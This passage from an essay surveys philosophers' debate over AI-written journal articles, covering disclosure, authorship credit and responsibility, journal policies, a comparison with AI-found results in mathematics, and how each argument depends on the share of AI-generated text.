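Dan Kaufman, a retired philosopher, is much angrier. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), he attacks the idea that philosophy accumulates important truths, so that only the result matters. He argues that philosophers have disagreed about every significant question for millennia, and that theories come back long after they were supposedly refuted. He also argues that beauty, obligation and virtue involve human feelings that an LLM lacks. He considers philosophy closer to literature than to science, so he thinks it matters whose ideas they are and how that person expresses them.

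His other complaint is that some philosophers at well-staffed departments now prefer to work "alone in a room with Claude or ChatGPT", although philosophy has been a conversation since Socrates. He says they also give AI research tasks that used to earn graduate students a little money.

Several people replied on Leiter Reports:

- David Wallace thinks the endless disagreement is partly a selection effect. Philosophers once asked whether matter is made of atoms, and when the question became answerable it moved to physics. The questions still called philosophical are those that nobody has settled.
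- Another commenter pointed to smaller truths, such as the fact that one view has an unexpected consequence or contradicts another. If philosophers can't discover even these, it is unclear what the conversation is for, and if they can, an LLM might help.
- Some noted that defenders of AI argue for their views in journals, at conferences and on blogs, which is hardly avoiding conversation.

Kaufman answered that he had never denied that philosophy makes progress, only that it makes the kind of progress many philosophers imagine. His view therefore allows philosophy to find smaller truths. His social complaint exempts philosophers with only a few overworked colleagues, and he offers no evidence that philosophers who use chatbots talk to other people less.

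Wallace asked whether the value of *Elbow Room*, Daniel Dennett's book on free will, lies mostly in what it did for readers or in the process by which Dennett came to write it. If the process matters most, an LLM can't do philosophy. Otherwise, it depends on whether an LLM can write something as good, and Wallace thinks none can yet. A commenter, Mitchell-Yellin, added that both answers can be correct. Using AI may destroy much of the value of writing for the author, while a reader of the same article loses nothing. This explains much of the disagreement between Goldstein and Kaufman. But journals exist mainly for readers, so the value of writing to the author is a better reason not to use an LLM oneself than to reject someone else's article.

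Kaufman was not persuaded, and quoted a later comment in which Goldstein said researchers have a duty to use every available resource to produce the best work they can. Clay and Ontiveros had already made a similar case in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, arguing that AI could change philosophy as much as writing did. But a duty to produce the best work requires using AI only if AI makes the work better, and Kaufman and BJPS disagree with Goldstein about what "better" means.

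### What one may ask of a person

Kyle van Oosterum, of the University of Southampton, wants to rely on writers' existing norms for human help. According to Weinberg (2026), in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?*, van Oosterum's principle is that whatever one may ask a human to do, one may, other things equal, ask an LLM to do. He presents as equivalent the claim that whatever it would be wrong to ask of a human is wrong to ask of an LLM, but this is a separate claim because it forbids uses of LLMs rather than permitting them. Weinberg combines the two into the principle that, in professional writing, it is permissible to have an LLM do a task if and only if it is permissible to have a human do it.

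Van Oosterum thinks this allows a writer to have an LLM transcribe interviews, raise objections, suggest cuts and do a final fact-check, but not to take credit for an article the LLM wrote.

Translation is an easy case. Authors may hire a translator and normally name them, so they may also have Claude translate a paper if they disclose it. Journals that accept disclosed AI translations follow the same norm.

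Copy-editing is almost as easy a case, since authors may also hire a human copy editor. The editor of *Ethics* made this comparison in the draft guidelines that Daily Nous quoted. BJPS objects to AI polishing because referees and editors would rather see the author's own phrasing. That objection is harder to reconcile with the principle, since it seems to apply equally to a human copy editor. Weinberg considers such conflicts with journal policies irrelevant because the principle is about what is morally permissible.

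A politician may publish a ghostwritten memoir, but a philosopher may not secretly have someone else write a journal article, so the principle also forbids secretly having an LLM write one. Goldstein's case is different because he acknowledged the help. Suppose a PhD student had written most of the article, starting from Goldstein's thesis and working under his direction. In many fields the student would be a co-author and a note of thanks at the end would not be enough, so by the principle it was not enough for Claude either.

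Goldstein could answer that a supervisor owes a student credit because the student has a career, and Claude has none. That is a good reason not to owe Claude credit, but readers also use the byline to learn who wrote an article, and they will assume that a sole author wrote it. Goldstein and PPA therefore owed readers a statement on the first page about Claude's role.

Both halves of the principle have counterexamples. It would be wrong to make an assistant rewrite an abstract 200 times overnight because it would exhaust them, but an LLM doesn't get exhausted. An editor may ask a colleague to write a referee report, but it doesn't follow that the editor may ask Claude, because authors want the judgment of a peer. The principle works well for ancillary tasks, but poorly when it matters who the helper is.

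### Credit and responsibility

Every policy studied in Purdy's *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* excludes AI authors, because the policies define authors as people who have integrity, can take responsibility for the accuracy of the content, and can answer for their decisions.

Eva and colleagues reply that the sponsor and the editors can answer for an AI-written paper. They also doubt that every paper needs an accountable author, since journals publish work by people who have died, and the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* considers papers by authors whose identity even the editors don't know. The example of dead authors is weak because they usually wrote the paper expecting to answer for it. The example of unknown authors is better, but it is a rare exception that the journal makes for a special purpose.

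The need for someone to take responsibility for an article is a good reason to require a human author or sponsor, but it doesn't count against Goldstein's article, since he put his name on it and can answer for its claims. But a normal byline also gives the named author full credit, and Goldstein deserved only part of the credit for the text. Authors have little reason to point this out. Loi (2025) observes in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* that disclosure damages their reputation most when the assistance was substantial.

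Another objection is that LLMs produce bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, statements made without regard for their truth. Eva and colleagues imagine that Edmund Gettier wrote his famous paper on knowledge only to get tenure and didn't care whether its conclusions were true. They think a journal should still have published it, because it was excellent and transformed the field, and because editors don't ask about authors' motives. Their argument is convincing for a paper as short and self-contained as Gettier's, which readers can judge for themselves. But most articles also report what other philosophers have written, and readers usually take those reports on trust, so a sponsor would have to check every one.

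### The comparison with mathematics

In July 2026, Matthew Braham asked on Daily Nous whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would be worth reading if an AI had written it. About a week later he reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old conjecture in algebra, with an explicit counterexample. Mathematicians began checking it, and Braham asked why philosophers should behave differently.

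Mathematicians care how a result came about. The Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, which Patrick Lin cited in the same discussion, warns that AI can produce plausible but unreliable arguments. Its first recommendation is to disclose AI use. But people can check whether a counterexample works without knowing who or what found it.

Philosophers can rarely separate the two questions this clearly. Lin argued against Braham that most philosophical claims can't be checked in a way that produces consensus. Braham gave good counterexamples, such as Kant's claim that his formulations of the categorical imperative are equivalent, which philosophers can test by argument. But the test is another philosophical argument, and Schwitzgebel's evidence about authorship helps readers decide whether that argument is worth their time.

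Even in mathematics, a correct paper may not be worth reading. Kenny Easwaran recounted a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. If a similar share of AI-written philosophy papers were worth reading, someone would have to find them without proof-checking software.

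### Which arguments depend on how common AI text is

Metcalf's argument is the one that depends most on the share of published articles written by LLMs. If that share were 1%, they could hardly crowd out innovative work. The complaint about flooding depends on the number of submissions, since a journal that receives a thousand AI-written papers still has to process them even if it rejects them all.

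Lazar's argument depends on how many AI-written articles carry an ordinary byline. If they make up 2% of publications, a hiring committee that treats every publication as the candidate's own work will rarely be wrong, but if they make up 40%, it will often be wrong and publications will no longer be much use as credentials. The share would matter much less if AI-written articles were clearly labeled.

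Schwitzgebel's argument holds whatever percentage of text is AI-generated, as long as readers know who wrote it. If they don't, they have to judge every article by the average. With the less reliable referees in the earlier example, 68% of published articles are worth reading when people write all of them, 65% when LLMs write a tenth, and 52% when LLMs write half. Unlabeled AI articles therefore reduce trust in human authors only slightly when their share is small, but much more as it grows.

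The BJPS view and the objection to misleading bylines don't depend on how much AI-generated text journals contain. A single AI-written article is out of place if philosophy has to be by persons, and a single misleading byline misinforms whoever reads it. The case for publishing doesn't depend on the amount either, because it concerns what an editor should do with one excellent paper.

Noichl's 12% includes papers that an LLM only polished or translated, so it is the wrong figure for the arguments that depend on one. Metcalf would need the share of articles that LLMs mostly wrote, and Lazar would need the share of those articles whose bylines don't show the LLM's role.
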